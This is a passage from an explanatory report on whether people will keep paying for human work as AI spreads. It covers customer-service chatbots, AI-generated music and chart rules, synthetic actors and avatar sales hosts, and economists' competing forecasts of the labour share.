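She would use either of the first two bots and avoid the third. If a pollster asked her whether companies must offer access to a human, she would say yes, because a quick route to an agent saves her 7 minutes. Gartner's 87 percent could include many people like her. When the survey asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human.

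A better bot would win over this caller, but not the secretary who liked to chat in the bank queue. Telling these two kinds of customer apart takes an experiment in which the person and the machine produce equal results. In a 2021 paper by Puntoni and two colleagues, described by Knowledge at Wharton, people choosing between eyeglasses of equal cost preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform and better. But they overwhelmingly preferred frames made by people, because they wanted unusual ones. In another study, people imagined getting a tattoo or having one removed, by a person or by a robot under a person's supervision, knowing that the results would be identical. They preferred the human in both cases, but were much more open to letting the robot remove a tattoo than apply one.

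Most customer service is like the lenses or the tattoo removal, because people don't use it to express their personality. The tattoo removal result suggests that people modestly prefer a human even for purely practical tasks, at least in imagined choices where the human costs no more. A customer with that modest preference will still use a good bot to avoid a 10-minute queue. She may want a person for a mortgage or a fraud case, when a mistake would be costly and she needs someone to explain what has happened. In a survey of 5,801 Americans in early 2025, 54 percent trusted human agents more than AI for recommendations about products or services, and 32 percent trusted AI more. The question was about trust in the advice, so better AI could change the answers.

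### Jobs and rules

The number of customer service jobs matters most for reading (d). Gartner (2022) estimated that the world had about 17 million contact centre agents and forecast that AI would cut the cost of their labour by $80 billion by 2026, or roughly $4,700 per agent. It also expected AI to automate one in ten agent interactions by then, up from about 1.6 percent, according to CIO Dive. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank have automated far more than one in ten of their text chats, but they are a poor guide to the whole industry because both have invested heavily in AI and the industry still handles many phone calls.

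In a later, broader survey in September and October 2025, Gartner asked 321 customer service leaders around the world about their plans. Gartner (2026) put in its headline that 85 percent were giving human agents more responsibilities, and stressed that only 31 percent had made or planned layoffs because of AI. But 63 percent were gradually reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left, which eliminates jobs without layoffs. Each manager's answer counts equally, so a firm with 50 agents has as much weight as one with 5,000.

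Companies were also still hiring people for the kind of entry-level service work that AI is taking over elsewhere. The recruitment firm in the Philippines made 6,319 job offers during the interview experiment, all for this kind of work.

Gartner has twice forecast a partial reversal. Gartner (2025) expected half of the organisations that planned large cuts in service staff to abandon those plans by 2027. Gartner (2026) expected half of the companies that had blamed AI for job cuts to hire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. Klarna's freelancers fit the second forecast quite well. But when a company rehires because its bot gives wrong answers, this shows that the bot was inadequate, and customers may be content with a later one.

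Cost could also keep humans employed. Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with generative AI would cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expected data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices, and companies to give AI harder cases that need more computing. In the condition *h* > *Q* + *C*, *C* would then be negative for offshore work, and companies might keep human agents even if customers did not care who answered. The forecast is at odds with Commonwealth Bank's decision to replace the workers in Johannesburg with AI to save money.

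According to the same forecast, new rules on AI will raise the volume of service with human help by 30 percent by 2028. A legal right to reach a person would protect some jobs whatever customers preferred, much as the union contract in Washington kept cinema musicians in work for a few months after sound arrived. Existing labour law protects some service workers better than others. In Australia, contractors generally fall outside the Fair Work Act's duties to consult staff and pay for redundancies, so when AI reduces the work, a bank can end an outsourcing contract more easily than it can dismiss its own employees. Commonwealth Bank employed the 45 workers whose jobs it restored, but not the hundreds in South Africa.

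## Songs and screen roles made by AI, 2023 to 2026

Music listeners have more choice than Commonwealth Bank's chat customers did. On a streaming service, songs by people and songs by machines cost a subscriber the same and are equally easy to play, so *C* in the condition *h* > *Q* + *C* is close to zero. But the services decide which songs to recommend, and listeners often don't know whether a person or a machine made a song.

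In January 2023 the Australian songwriter Nick Cave answered a fan who had sent him lyrics written by ChatGPT in his style. Cave accepted that a program might one day produce a song that sounded like an original, but he predicted that it would always be a replica, because songs come out of suffering and data does not suffer. That April an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", with imitations of Drake's and the Weeknd's voices, and streaming services removed it after Universal Music objected. By the spring of 2024 the programs Suno and Udio could generate a whole song with vocals from a sentence of instructions.

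The actor Tom Hanks made a less confident forecast in May 2023, while discussing on a podcast AI versions of himself that could keep acting after his death. He was sure that people could tell the difference, but he wondered whether they would care, and thought some would not.

CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors, commissioned a study that estimated that nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, would be "at risk" by 2028. Revenue can be at risk without being lost, so almost any outcome in 2028 would fit that forecast.

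### Can listeners tell?

In October 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos ran the most widely quoted listening test. They played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were, and 97 percent of participants failed the test, according to Deezer (2025). More than half said being unable to tell made them uncomfortable.

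The 97 percent failure rate is much worse than chance if passing meant getting all three tracks right. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would pass 12.5 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of listeners passed. The simplest explanation is that they assumed music was human unless something sounded wrong. A listener who heard no difference and called any track human 80 percent of the time would have a 3.2 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of getting two AI tracks and one human track right.

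The choice of tracks may also have misled people. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock, and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Three tracks can't show how often people would be fooled across all music. The test also didn't measure which track people liked best, so it gives little evidence about *Q*, the difference in quality as listeners hear it.

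Deezer and Ipsos repeated the survey a year later. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists held no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined Deezer from other services in October, and nearly 57 percent had at least one fully AI-generated track.

This striking gap does not mean that AI music makes up much of what people play. If one in every 1,000 tracks in people's libraries were AI-made, a library of 850 tracks would have a 57 percent chance of containing at least one. People who had just changed services may also differ from the survey's respondents.

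### Half the uploads, a sliver of the plays

Deezer began scanning for AI music in January 2025, when about 10 percent of daily uploads were AI-made, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The share reached 34 percent that November and passed 50 percent on peak days in June 2026, when Deezer was receiving about 90,000 AI tracks a day.

People played very little of the AI music uploaded to streaming services. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fully AI-generated music at between 1 and 3 percent of all streams, up from about 0.5 percent in November 2025. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were entirely AI-generated and that they accounted for less than 0.5 percent of listening, AppleInsider reports.

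Deezer judged up to 85 percent of plays of AI-made music on its service fraudulent in 2025, meaning they did not come from real listeners, compared with 8 percent of streams across its whole catalogue. Most streaming services pay artists from a fixed pool in proportion to their share of plays, so fake plays are profitable. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that each fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else.

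AI songs suit streaming fraud because a fraudster can spread fake plays across thousands of songs without having to obtain thousands of human recordings. In a hypothetical case, a service divides a fixed $1 million among musicians according to their share of 250 million plays. A fraudster uploads 10,000 AI songs and has bots play each one 500 times, too few for any single song to look suspicious. He now has 5 million of 255 million plays and collects about $19,600 that would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

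AI music accounts for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, but if 85 percent of those are fake, genuine listening to it makes up only 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. The same calculation for November 2025, when Deezer put fraud at up to 70 percent of AI streams, gives 0.15 percent. The genuine share may therefore have tripled in under a year or not grown at all.

These figures support reading (a), that most of the audience stays with human work, but they exaggerate listeners' rejection of AI. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its automatic recommendations and its own playlists, and it says this is why their share of plays is so low. Comparing uploads with plays also puts AI tracks at a disadvantage, because people spend much of their time on older songs and most new uploads by humans get few plays too. A better comparison would be between AI and human tracks released in the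 same month by equally unknown artists.

Moussallam, a researcher at Deezer, told Michigan Public (2025) that he had looked into whether the AI uploads belonged to a new genre or whether young people were moving to AI music. He found neither, and much of the material was essentially spam.

### Records that reached the charts

A few AI records have found listeners and reached the charts. Those charts measure very different things, so a number one on one chart can mean less than a number 58 on another.

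| Record | Best position | What the chart counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust (2025) | No. 1, Billboard Country Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet (2025) | No. 20, Billboard Hot R&B Songs | Streams, radio plays and sales |
| "Like a Prayer", Josh Fawaz (2026) | No. 2, ARIA Top 20 Australian Singles | Sales and streams, for Australian acts only |
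| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin (2026) | No. 58, Billboard Hot 100 | Streams, radio plays and sales |

Breaking Rust is an AI country singer whose publicity pictures are also AI-generated. Its song "Walk My Walk" made headlines around the world in November 2025 when it topped the country download chart, but few people still buy downloads. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) says that about a thousand sales are enough to appear on that chart. AI Musicpreneur, a marketing site, says the song reached number one with roughly 3,000 sales, or about $3,000 for the week at around a dollar each.

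Xania Monet is an avatar for Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who uses Suno to set her own words to music. Monet's song "Let Go, Let God" reached No. 3 on the Hot Gospel Songs chart, and she was the first known AI artist on a Billboard radio chart, entering Adult R&B Airplay at No. 30, according to VICE. Radio charts measure what stations choose to broadcast, so they are better evidence of stations' choices than of listeners' preferences. Jones also signed a record deal reportedly worth several million dollars.

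The Hot 100 is the hardest of these charts to enter because it covers every genre and combines streams, radio and sales. Billboard gives more weight to a paying subscriber's play than to a free one. Since January 2026 its album chart has counted 1,000 subscription streams or 2,500 free ones as one album sale, according to Blake's *Billboard Announces Major Rule Change That Could Shake Up Hip-Hop Sales*. YouTube objected to this weighting and stopped supplying its data that month, so the American charts now miss much of the free listening to both human and AI music.

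"Rubberz" was the first AI-generated song to reach the Hot 100. Its artist, Fenix Flexin, is a real rapper from Los Angeles and a member of Shoreline Mafia, but the voice on the record sounds like a British crooner. Defector called the song one of the biggest records of the year.

Breaking Rust was the only one of the four acts in the table with nothing familiar to offer. Fawaz's record was a cover of one of Madonna's best-known songs, with AI-generated vocals and drums. Monet's lyrics came from a living woman whose story fans could follow, and Flexin already had an audience. Their success shows that listeners will accept a synthetic voice, as Hatsune Miku's fans did, but not that they would follow a performer with no human attached.

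### What happened when people found out

The Velvet Sundown, a 1970s-style rock band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025, is the best-known case of an AI act that people took for human. Singh (2025) reported for Reuters in *Are you listening to bots?* that it had gained around a million monthly listeners before people learned it was AI. Spotify's monthly count includes anyone who played a song in the previous 28 days, so it counts a curious news reader the same as a fan. The total can't show how many people stopped listening because of the news.

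The evidence from 2026 is somewhat better. Listeners suspected "Rubberz" of being AI even before its official release, based on snippets Flexin had posted. He and his producer denied it for months while the song climbed. In late July the producer Medasin published a detailed breakdown showing how easily he could copy the vocal style with a program called Treblo. Flexin responded with the separate instrument tracks, but deleted his video after Medasin showed that software can extract such tracks from any finished song. Treblo then released a tool for recognising its own output, which rated the song "Very likely Treblo" when Stereogum tried it for *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026).

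Flexin admitted using AI that August (Catlin 2026, *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With*). The record became a hit despite the public argument. But the people who argue online about a song's origins are a small part of its audience, and many other listeners had probably heard only the denials, or nothing about the dispute.

Fawaz updated the credits of "Like a Prayer" to disclose its AI vocals and drums, and the record was still fourth on its chart on August 25, after 16 weeks (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*). It had peaked at No. 2 in May. A two-place fall since then looks normal for a hit, so disclosure does not seem to have driven many listeners away.

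Americans' stated interest in AI music fell during 2025. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by Luminate, the company that supplies Billboard's data, which measured net interest as the share of people who were positive minus the share who were negative. Net interest fell from −13 percent in May 2025 to −20 percent in November, with the sharpest decline among the young. About a third of respondents were indifferent. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip an AI song without listening. Many of the people who said this must have been playing AI songs without knowing it.

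*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) announced that Deezer will add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results. In the 2025 survey, 45 percent of streaming users said they would like such a filter, and 41 percent said so in 2026. Because the switch is free and takes seconds to use, the share of users who turn it on will be a better measure of how many want it than the survey answers. The switch will be off by default, however, so a low share would partly reflect people who never noticed it.

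### Labels and chart rules

Music companies and platforms worked on rules for AI music in the summer of 2026. In July the main trade bodies proposed two labels. According to Smithsonian Magazine, "AI" in capitals would mean that the technology made all or most of a recording's creative elements, including the lead vocal or the main instruments, and "ai" in lower case would mean that humans had substantially created the recording with some help from AI. Fawaz's cover would be labelled "AI" even though people wrote the song.

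Spotify asked artists in August to disclose their use of AI and promised to label profiles built around an AI-generated identity as "AI Personas" from mid-September. It also planned to leave their music out of its recommendations unless users chose otherwise. Apple Music announced its own labels nine days later. Billboard will label AI songs but has not barred them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*, which also reports the Spotify and Apple Music changes.

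Other chart companies have gone further. To chart, a recording made with AI must now meet the requirements of IFPI (2026), the recording industry's international body: it must be "substantially human made", come from an authorised AI service and raise no suspicion of chart manipulation. IFPI applies these principles to the 11 chart programmes it runs, from Mexico to Vietnam, and is working to extend them to 24 more countries. In Australia, ARIA (2026) barred wholly AI-generated tracks from the chart dated August 31, and it can ask for the return of a number one award. ARIA told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that "Like a Prayer" does not meet the new requirements.

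ARIA's charts leave out a record that thousands of Australians play, so they aren't quite the "transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes" that Annabelle Herd, who runs ARIA, said they would remain. They are now closer to a competition with entry rules. In the latest Deezer survey, 60 percent of people who use streaming services wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts. But excluding these songs also means that the official charts in many countries will no longer show whether audiences are choosing them.

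Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that the industry's definitions cover the recording but ignore AI-assisted songwriting. Australia's chart rules do require that humans wrote the song, but this is hard to enforce because a chatbot's lyrics leave no trace in the audio once a person has sung them.

Detecting AI audio is more reliable. Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a busy day, when roughly 90,000 tracks of each kind arrive, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Volunteers who track AI acts on Spotify with less refined tools told 404 Media that they also make mistakes, which are hard to check.

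### Songs people choose and songs that play in the background

If listeners prefer human performers because they know and care about them, that preference would be strong when someone looks up a favourite singer's new album. It would be close to nothing when someone asks a music service for an hour of quiet piano while she works, because the service picks the performers and she may never learn their names.

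The platforms' published figures do not divide plays this way, but the indirect evidence fits the distinction. AI music reached people's libraries mostly without their noticing, since three quarters of streaming users thought they had none. It has barely entered listening to famous artists, apart from a handful of hits, most of which relied on a person or song people already knew. Respondents to the Deezer survey made a similar distinction about their favourite artist, with 54 percent finding it unacceptable to create a full track with little human involvement and 45 percent accepting AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

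Background music is therefore the market more exposed to AI, and its suppliers largely decide what people hear. The big services now use that power to keep AI music out of their recommendations. Their reasons include fraud, copyright and relations with record companies, but they could change their minds if licensed AI music became cheaper than human recordings. Universal and Warner have already struck licensing deals with AI music companies they had sued. Barmack, in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, thinks the platforms are labelling AI music because they expect people to listen to more of it.

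The loyalty of pop fans would be little comfort to a musician who writes mood music. Listeners who want quiet piano don't search for her by name, so she depends on the streaming service to put her on a playlist.

### Concerts

Spending on concerts kept rising while streaming services took in large numbers of AI songs. Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, had revenue of about $25 billion in 2025, up from about $23 billion in 2024, and more than 150 million people attended its shows. It will report full-year 2026 results in early 2027.

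AI music earns very little compared with live concerts. The recording industry reports that streaming brought in about $20 billion worldwide in 2024. If AI songs had earned half a percent of that, a generous estimate given Apple's and Deezer's figures, they would have made $100 million. Live Nation alone took in 250 times as much.

This supports reading (c), a paying niche, and for the biggest stars it supports a stronger claim. It is weak evidence that audiences place a premium on human performers as such, because AI acts give almost no concerts that people could choose instead. Higher prices also account for some of the growth. The money is concentrated on acts that can fill large venues, the pattern Koenig found when television arrived.

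### Synthetic actors

The argument over AI performers has been louder in screen acting than in music, but there is much less evidence about what audiences prefer. In September 2025 Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actor and producer, told an industry gathering in Zurich that talent agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, a young actress her company had generated with AI. Van der Velden had written that audiences care about the story, not whether the star has a pulse.

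SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, replied that Norwood was a character generated by a computer program trained on real performers' work without permission or pay. The union said that, from what it had seen, audiences had no interest in watching material "untethered from the human experience", but also that such characters would put actors out of work. For that to happen, either studios would have to switch to synthetic performers against their audiences' wishes, as cinema owners did with musicians, or viewers would have to care less than the union believes.

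The union had already prepared for the first possibility. AI was one of the main issues in its 118-day strike in 2023. The contract that ended it requires studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and pay for it, and to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a wholly synthetic performer in place of an actor. Like the cinema musicians' contract in Washington, the contract may preserve some jobs whatever audiences prefer, so employment in Hollywood will be a poor measure of what viewers want.

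Norwood has been known far more for the controversy around her than for her performances. Millions of people read about her, and her reception resembles that of the virtual idol Kyoko Date. A fair test would compare a film or series that viewers paid to see, with her in a leading role, to a similar production with an unknown human actress.

### Short dramas and shopping hosts in China

Synthetic performers are more likely to find an audience in China. Producers there have begun to use AI to make some microdramas, which are serials made for phones with episodes of a minute or two. Viewers typically watch the first few episodes free and pay to unlock the rest. Microdramas brought in about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in 2024, more than Chinese cinemas took.

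Microdramas lack most of what would protect a human actor. People watch for the next plot twist, the performers are usually unknown, and budgets are so small that wages and sets make up much of the cost. In the condition *h* > *Q* + *C*, *h* is therefore probably small and *C* is large. This has yet to be shown, because total sales of microdramas don't show how viewers of AI-made ones compare with viewers of the rest. Reliable counts of acting jobs gained or lost are also hard to find.

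A sales figure is available from live shopping, in which presenters sell goods on video to people who can order while they watch. In June 2025 the Chinese entrepreneur and presenter Luo Yonghao let AI-generated versions of himself and his co-host run a broadcast on a shopping site owned by Baidu. According to Baidu, it lasted more than six hours, drew over 13 million viewers and sold 55 million yuan (about $7.7 million) of goods. A few weeks earlier, Luo had presented in person on the same site for about four hours.

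Baidu supplied the technology, so it had an interest in a high sales figure, and the novelty probably attracted some of the viewers. The two totals are also hard to compare because one broadcast was longer. Still, customers spent money with a synthetic presenter, whereas the streamer N3on's AI stream met a backlash. Luo's audience wanted a bargain recommended by a familiar face.

The avatar depended on the reputation Luo had spent years building, and it let him sell for more hours without being there. Instead of paying a presenter nobody has heard of, a company could generate a face from scratch, and shoppers who care only about the price would have little reason to object.

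## Economists' forecasts of demand for human work

A trade can lose most of its human workers while overall employment holds up, because buyers who save money on one thing spend it on another. A streaming service might drop a composer of mood music, for example, and families with more to spend might hire her to teach piano. Economists who were optimistic about human work in 2026 mostly had something like this in mind. They expected heavy losses in some markets and growth in others, so they were defending reading (d), on how many people earn a living, for the whole economy and not for each profession.

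Much of the argument concerns the labour share, the fraction of total income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the labour share has been about 60 percent for a very long time. It can fall even when jobs are plentiful and wages are rising. For example, if a country's income grows from $100 billion to $1,000 billion and the labour share drops from 60 to 10 percent, workers' total pay still rises from $60 billion to $100 billion.

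### Jobs that machines could have taken years ago

In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Ozimek infers from jobs that have survived automation that customers want to deal with a person and will continue to. He begins with the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895. It needed no pianist, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists and hardly anyone uses a player piano. The Chili's restaurant chain began putting ordering tablets on its tables in 2013, but government statisticians expect the number of American waiters to fall by only 1 percent within a decade. There are still 3.2 million cashiers despite self-checkout, and 67,500 travel agents despite online booking.

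The jobs may instead have survived because the machines did only part of the work. A tablet can't carry plates or calm a table whose food is late, and a self-checkout machine makes the customer do the scanning. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports on a book in which three economists argue that the messiest jobs, not the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI. If that is why restaurants keep their waiters, the waiters are safe only until a robot can cope with a busy dining room, whereas a human premium would protect them even after that. The player piano is a better example of such a premium, since the machine did the whole job, but Ozimek himself says that recordings became the greater threat to live musicians.

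Ozimek's second claim is that the human touch is what economists call a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. Expensive restaurants have more staff and fewer tablets, and few people would buy a luxury watch from a kiosk. He admits that hard evidence is scarce. If AI makes a country much richer, he expects its people to spend more on fine dining, personal trainers and handmade goods.

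The number of musicians per head has fallen since 1900, although Americans have become many times richer. One reader of the essay asked how live music could be a normal good if a richer country bought less of it. Another answered that horses were a normal good in 1880 and still are, because in any given year richer people buy more of them, yet there are far fewer horses now that people have cars. Comparing rich and poor people in the same year shows the effect of income, but comparing 1900 with 2026 also includes the effects of everything invented in between.

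This answer defends the economic term but weakens the forecast, because AI is another invention and could reduce demand for a normal good as the car reduced demand for horses. Ozimek accepts part of this. He writes that better quality or lower cost can outweigh the value people place on the human touch (the condition *h* > *Q* + *C* in words), and gives cinema musicians as an example.

### What people buy as they get richer

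Even without new inventions, it is not enough for human work to be a normal good, one people buy more of as their incomes rise, to keep a growing share of people in work. Income elasticity measures how strongly spending on something responds to income. Spending rises in proportion to income at an elasticity of 1, more slowly below 1, and faster above 1.

Suppose a family earns $50,000 and spends $5,000 of it on groceries, with an income elasticity of 0.5, and $5,000 on personal services, with an income elasticity of 1.5. If the family's income doubles, it will spend about $7,100 on groceries and $14,100 on services. Both are normal goods, but groceries fall from 10 to 7 percent of the family's income and services rise from 10 to 14 percent.

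Imas builds his forecast on this difference. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and now less than 2 percent do. Americans eat at least as much now, but machines made food cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. He expects AI to do the same to everything that machines can produce. Spending and jobs would then move to what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services in which a human's involvement is part of the value. His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, personal chefs, craft brewers and clergy.

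Imas relies on a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of the historical movement of spending and work between sectors, and that changes in relative prices explain the rest. Prices can still add to the effect, because a string quartet needs as many players as it always has and so becomes expensive compared with things that machines make ever more cheaply. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually regard it as a problem, but Imas sees it as a way of keeping people in paid work.

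As evidence of current tastes, Imas compares spending by rich and poor American households. In 2022 the fifth of households with the highest incomes spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the fifth with the lowest. The gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. These categories are a rough guide to demand for human contact, since a restaurant bill pays for the food as well as the waiter, and a family may pay university fees mainly for the degree. The economist Joachim Hubmer used a more direct measure, the amount of labour in the supply chains of the things people buy, and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

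Imas also thinks this demand will not run out. Part of the appeal of human-made art prints in his experiment with Mandel was having something that others could not, and the wish to have more than others can never be satisfied for everyone. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026) for Fortune, *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, Imas pointed to billionaires, who could sit on an island with every film and video game ever made but instead go on podcasts and to performances.

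Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of a rich economy, a weaker claim than many summaries suggest. He does not say that the labour share will rise or even hold steady. He thinks the outlook may be worse for poorer countries that depend on making commodities for rich ones.

### A formula in which human work takes nearly all the money

Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch, is the most careful sceptic in this debate. He nevertheless begins his essay for Forethought by making the optimists' case better than most of them do. He assumes that machines can do everything people can, and that consumers get satisfaction *u* from machine-made goods, *K*, and from human work, *L*, according to the formula

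*u*(*K*, *L*) = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*),

where e is about 2.718. However many goods the machines make, they never give anyone more than 10 units of satisfaction. Human work never gives more than 1, and people can live well without it. In both cases each extra unit adds less than the one before.

Trammell works out how people divide their money using the rule that prices settle in proportion to marginal utility, the satisfaction from one more unit. If one more robot-made chair gave more satisfaction per dollar than one more concert, people would buy chairs and skip concerts until the prices adjusted. Marginal utility is 10e^−*K* for machine-made goods and e^−*L* for human work, and multiplying each by its quantity gives the relative amounts people spend. The number of workers doesn't grow, so *L* can stay at 1 while *K* rises.

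| Machine-made goods, *K* | Relative spending on machine-made goods | Relative spending on human work | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9 percent |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52 percent |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99 percent |

At *K* = 5, people already have 9.93 of the 10 units of satisfaction that machines can give them, so doubling the supply of machine-made goods would add very little. The price of these goods falls to about 1/150 of what it was, and the machines' owners take in far less money. Human work is the only thing people still want more of, although it has not improved.

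The labour share falls from about 11 percent at *K* = 0.5 to 9 percent at *K* = 1 before it rises. A fall in the early years of automation would therefore be consistent with the optimists' story, which makes the story harder to test.

Human work is a luxury in this economy. When *K* is 5 and most people have an average budget, a person with that budget spends 52 percent of it on human work. Someone with half as much would spend about 20 percent, and someone with twice as much about 68 percent. Trammell thinks most economic models miss this possibility because they treat all consumption as a single good, which rules out luxuries.

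### New goods

Trammell doesn't think the economy will follow this formula for long, because the limit of 10 would not stay fixed. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people produced horses, cheese and yurts and a few sang for a living. The economist might have reasoned that herders would produce ever more horses and cheese until nobody wanted more, and people would then spend nearly all their money on songs. A thousand years later, singers' share of spending is still close to zero. People invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace.

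He therefore replaces the fixed limit with a number *N* that rises as people, or machines, invent new things:

*u* = *N*(1 − e^−*K*/*N*) + (1 − e^−*L*).

When *N* is 10, this is the same as the first formula, except that machine-made goods are counted in units a tenth the size. The effect of increasing *K* depends on *N*. The table again keeps *L* at 1.

| Machine-made goods, *K* | Labour share if nobody invents anything (*N* = 10) | Labour share if *N* grows as fast as *K* |
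|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 | 52 percent | 2 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent | 1 percent |

The same growth in output can therefore leave workers with nearly all of that output or almost none of it. If *N* triples while *K* grows tenfold, the labour share ends about where it began, at 9 percent. Optimists and sceptics disagree largely about how fast new goods will appear, which nobody can predict from a survey of what people want today. Trammell expects AI to make new goods appear faster, because machines will also do the inventing.

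The same thing has happened on a small scale with soft drinks. The Coca-Cola Company could limit the supply of its original drink as it liked, a stronger position than workers have ever had. Yet the drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, according to Forethought, because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Many people still love the original, but that didn't stop the market for other drinks from growing.

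Labour has been the main exception to this pattern. Nobody found a good substitute for nurses, teachers or hairdressers, but Trammell attributes this to machines being unable to do their work. He told Patel that no product has yet been completely automated if one counts everything that went into making it. Even for American computers and electronics, workers along the supply chain receive about half the value. Imas relies on the history of workers moving from farms to factories, but automation was only partial then and displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't do, so that history does not show what happens when being human is all that people have to offer.

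Trammell grants that this may sometimes be enough. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs play, and he finds it hard to imagine that football will be different. He told Patel that a negligible share for human performers was his "central prediction", though it could go either way.

### Other things that stay scarce

Human work would also compete for spending with everything else that machines can't multiply. Trammell lists beaches, historical artefacts, minerals, restricted road lanes and anything under patent among these. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 percent, and their workers' wages come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

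Some goods keep their value because people use them against each other. If two companies are in a lawsuit and one doubles its spending on AI lawyers, the other may feel it has to do the same. Armies, advertisers and computer security teams face similar pressure. More output doesn't satisfy anyone in such a contest, so spending on it can grow as fast as the economy or faster, even if no human takes part.

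The desire for status could support demand for human labour, since hiring people is a way to show off when everything else is cheap. Trammell replies that the rich also compete by owning things, such as sports teams and space companies, or by ranking higher among the wealthiest.

### Time

A person can buy more goods every year but can't buy a longer day. Trammell shows what follows with another formula, in which *L* is now the fraction of her time that someone spends on human-made experiences and *N* is the quality of machine-made ones:

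*u*(*K*, *L*) = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^−*K*) + *L*.

An hour with a human performer is worth 1 to the consumer, and an hour with the machine's product is worth *N*(1 − e^−*K*). If *K* is 3 and *N* is 1, the machine's hour is worth 0.95, so she spends all her time with humans. If *N* rises to 1.1, the machine's hour is worth 1.05 and she spends no time with humans, even if their tickets are free. In the earlier formulas, a rich consumer bought human work because she had enough of everything else. Here she stops buying it, because a concert would take up an evening she could spend on something she enjoys more.

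The switch is so sudden because the formula assumes that people never tire of anything. Real people like variety and differ in their tastes, so the change would be gradual and probably incomplete. But a similar switch has happened before, when Americans left live theatre for films, partly because films were cheap. Trammell notes that people still spend much more on films than on plays, although a theatre ticket often costs more. Concerts are a counterexample so far, since spending on them has kept rising while recorded music has become almost free.

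This argument is about *Q* rising in the condition *h* > *Q* + *C*. It also applies to meals, since eating a human-cooked dinner leaves no appetite for a better one, and to furniture, since a human-made piece takes up room in the house that a better one could fill.

One reader of Trammell's essay objected that people come to a workshop for the person leading it, so one led by a robot would not be a slightly worse version of the same thing. The reader also thought markets make substitutes look more popular than they are, because people pay for an experience before they know how good it is, and a company with enough advertising can sell them a poor one. This might explain some disappointing purchases, but it is less convincing for something people buy every week.

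### Performers or nurses

Imas and Trammell argued about this in the comments under Imas's essay, and then in person with Patel in June 2026. Trammell had pointed out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. Imas answered that performers were a misleading example. He was thinking of care, education, hospitality and therapy, on which people have always spent a great deal. He told Patel that the ballerina is the "wrong reference class", meaning that performers are the wrong past cases for judging the forecast.

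How much work the human premium could support depends heavily on which sectors it applies to. If it matters only in the arts, it supports a sector whose wages are under 0.6 percent of GDP. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in the sectors he has in mind. The newsletter Economics of AI puts health care and social assistance alone at 23.9 million private-sector jobs in June 2026, about 15 percent of the payroll total. On that basis, 50 million jobs would be roughly 31 percent of the total.

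Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen and could keep rising. Imas conceded that he had overstated how different their questions were. They still disagreed mainly about how much of a nurse's or a barista's pay depends on the worker being human.

The figure of 50 million probably overestimates the number of jobs that depend on human contact, because it covers whole sectors. Hospitals employ accountants and laundry workers, and patients don't care whether a person or a machine checks the invoices. If only a fifth of the work in these sectors involved contact that people value, that would be 10 million full-time jobs, or about 6 percent of all jobs.

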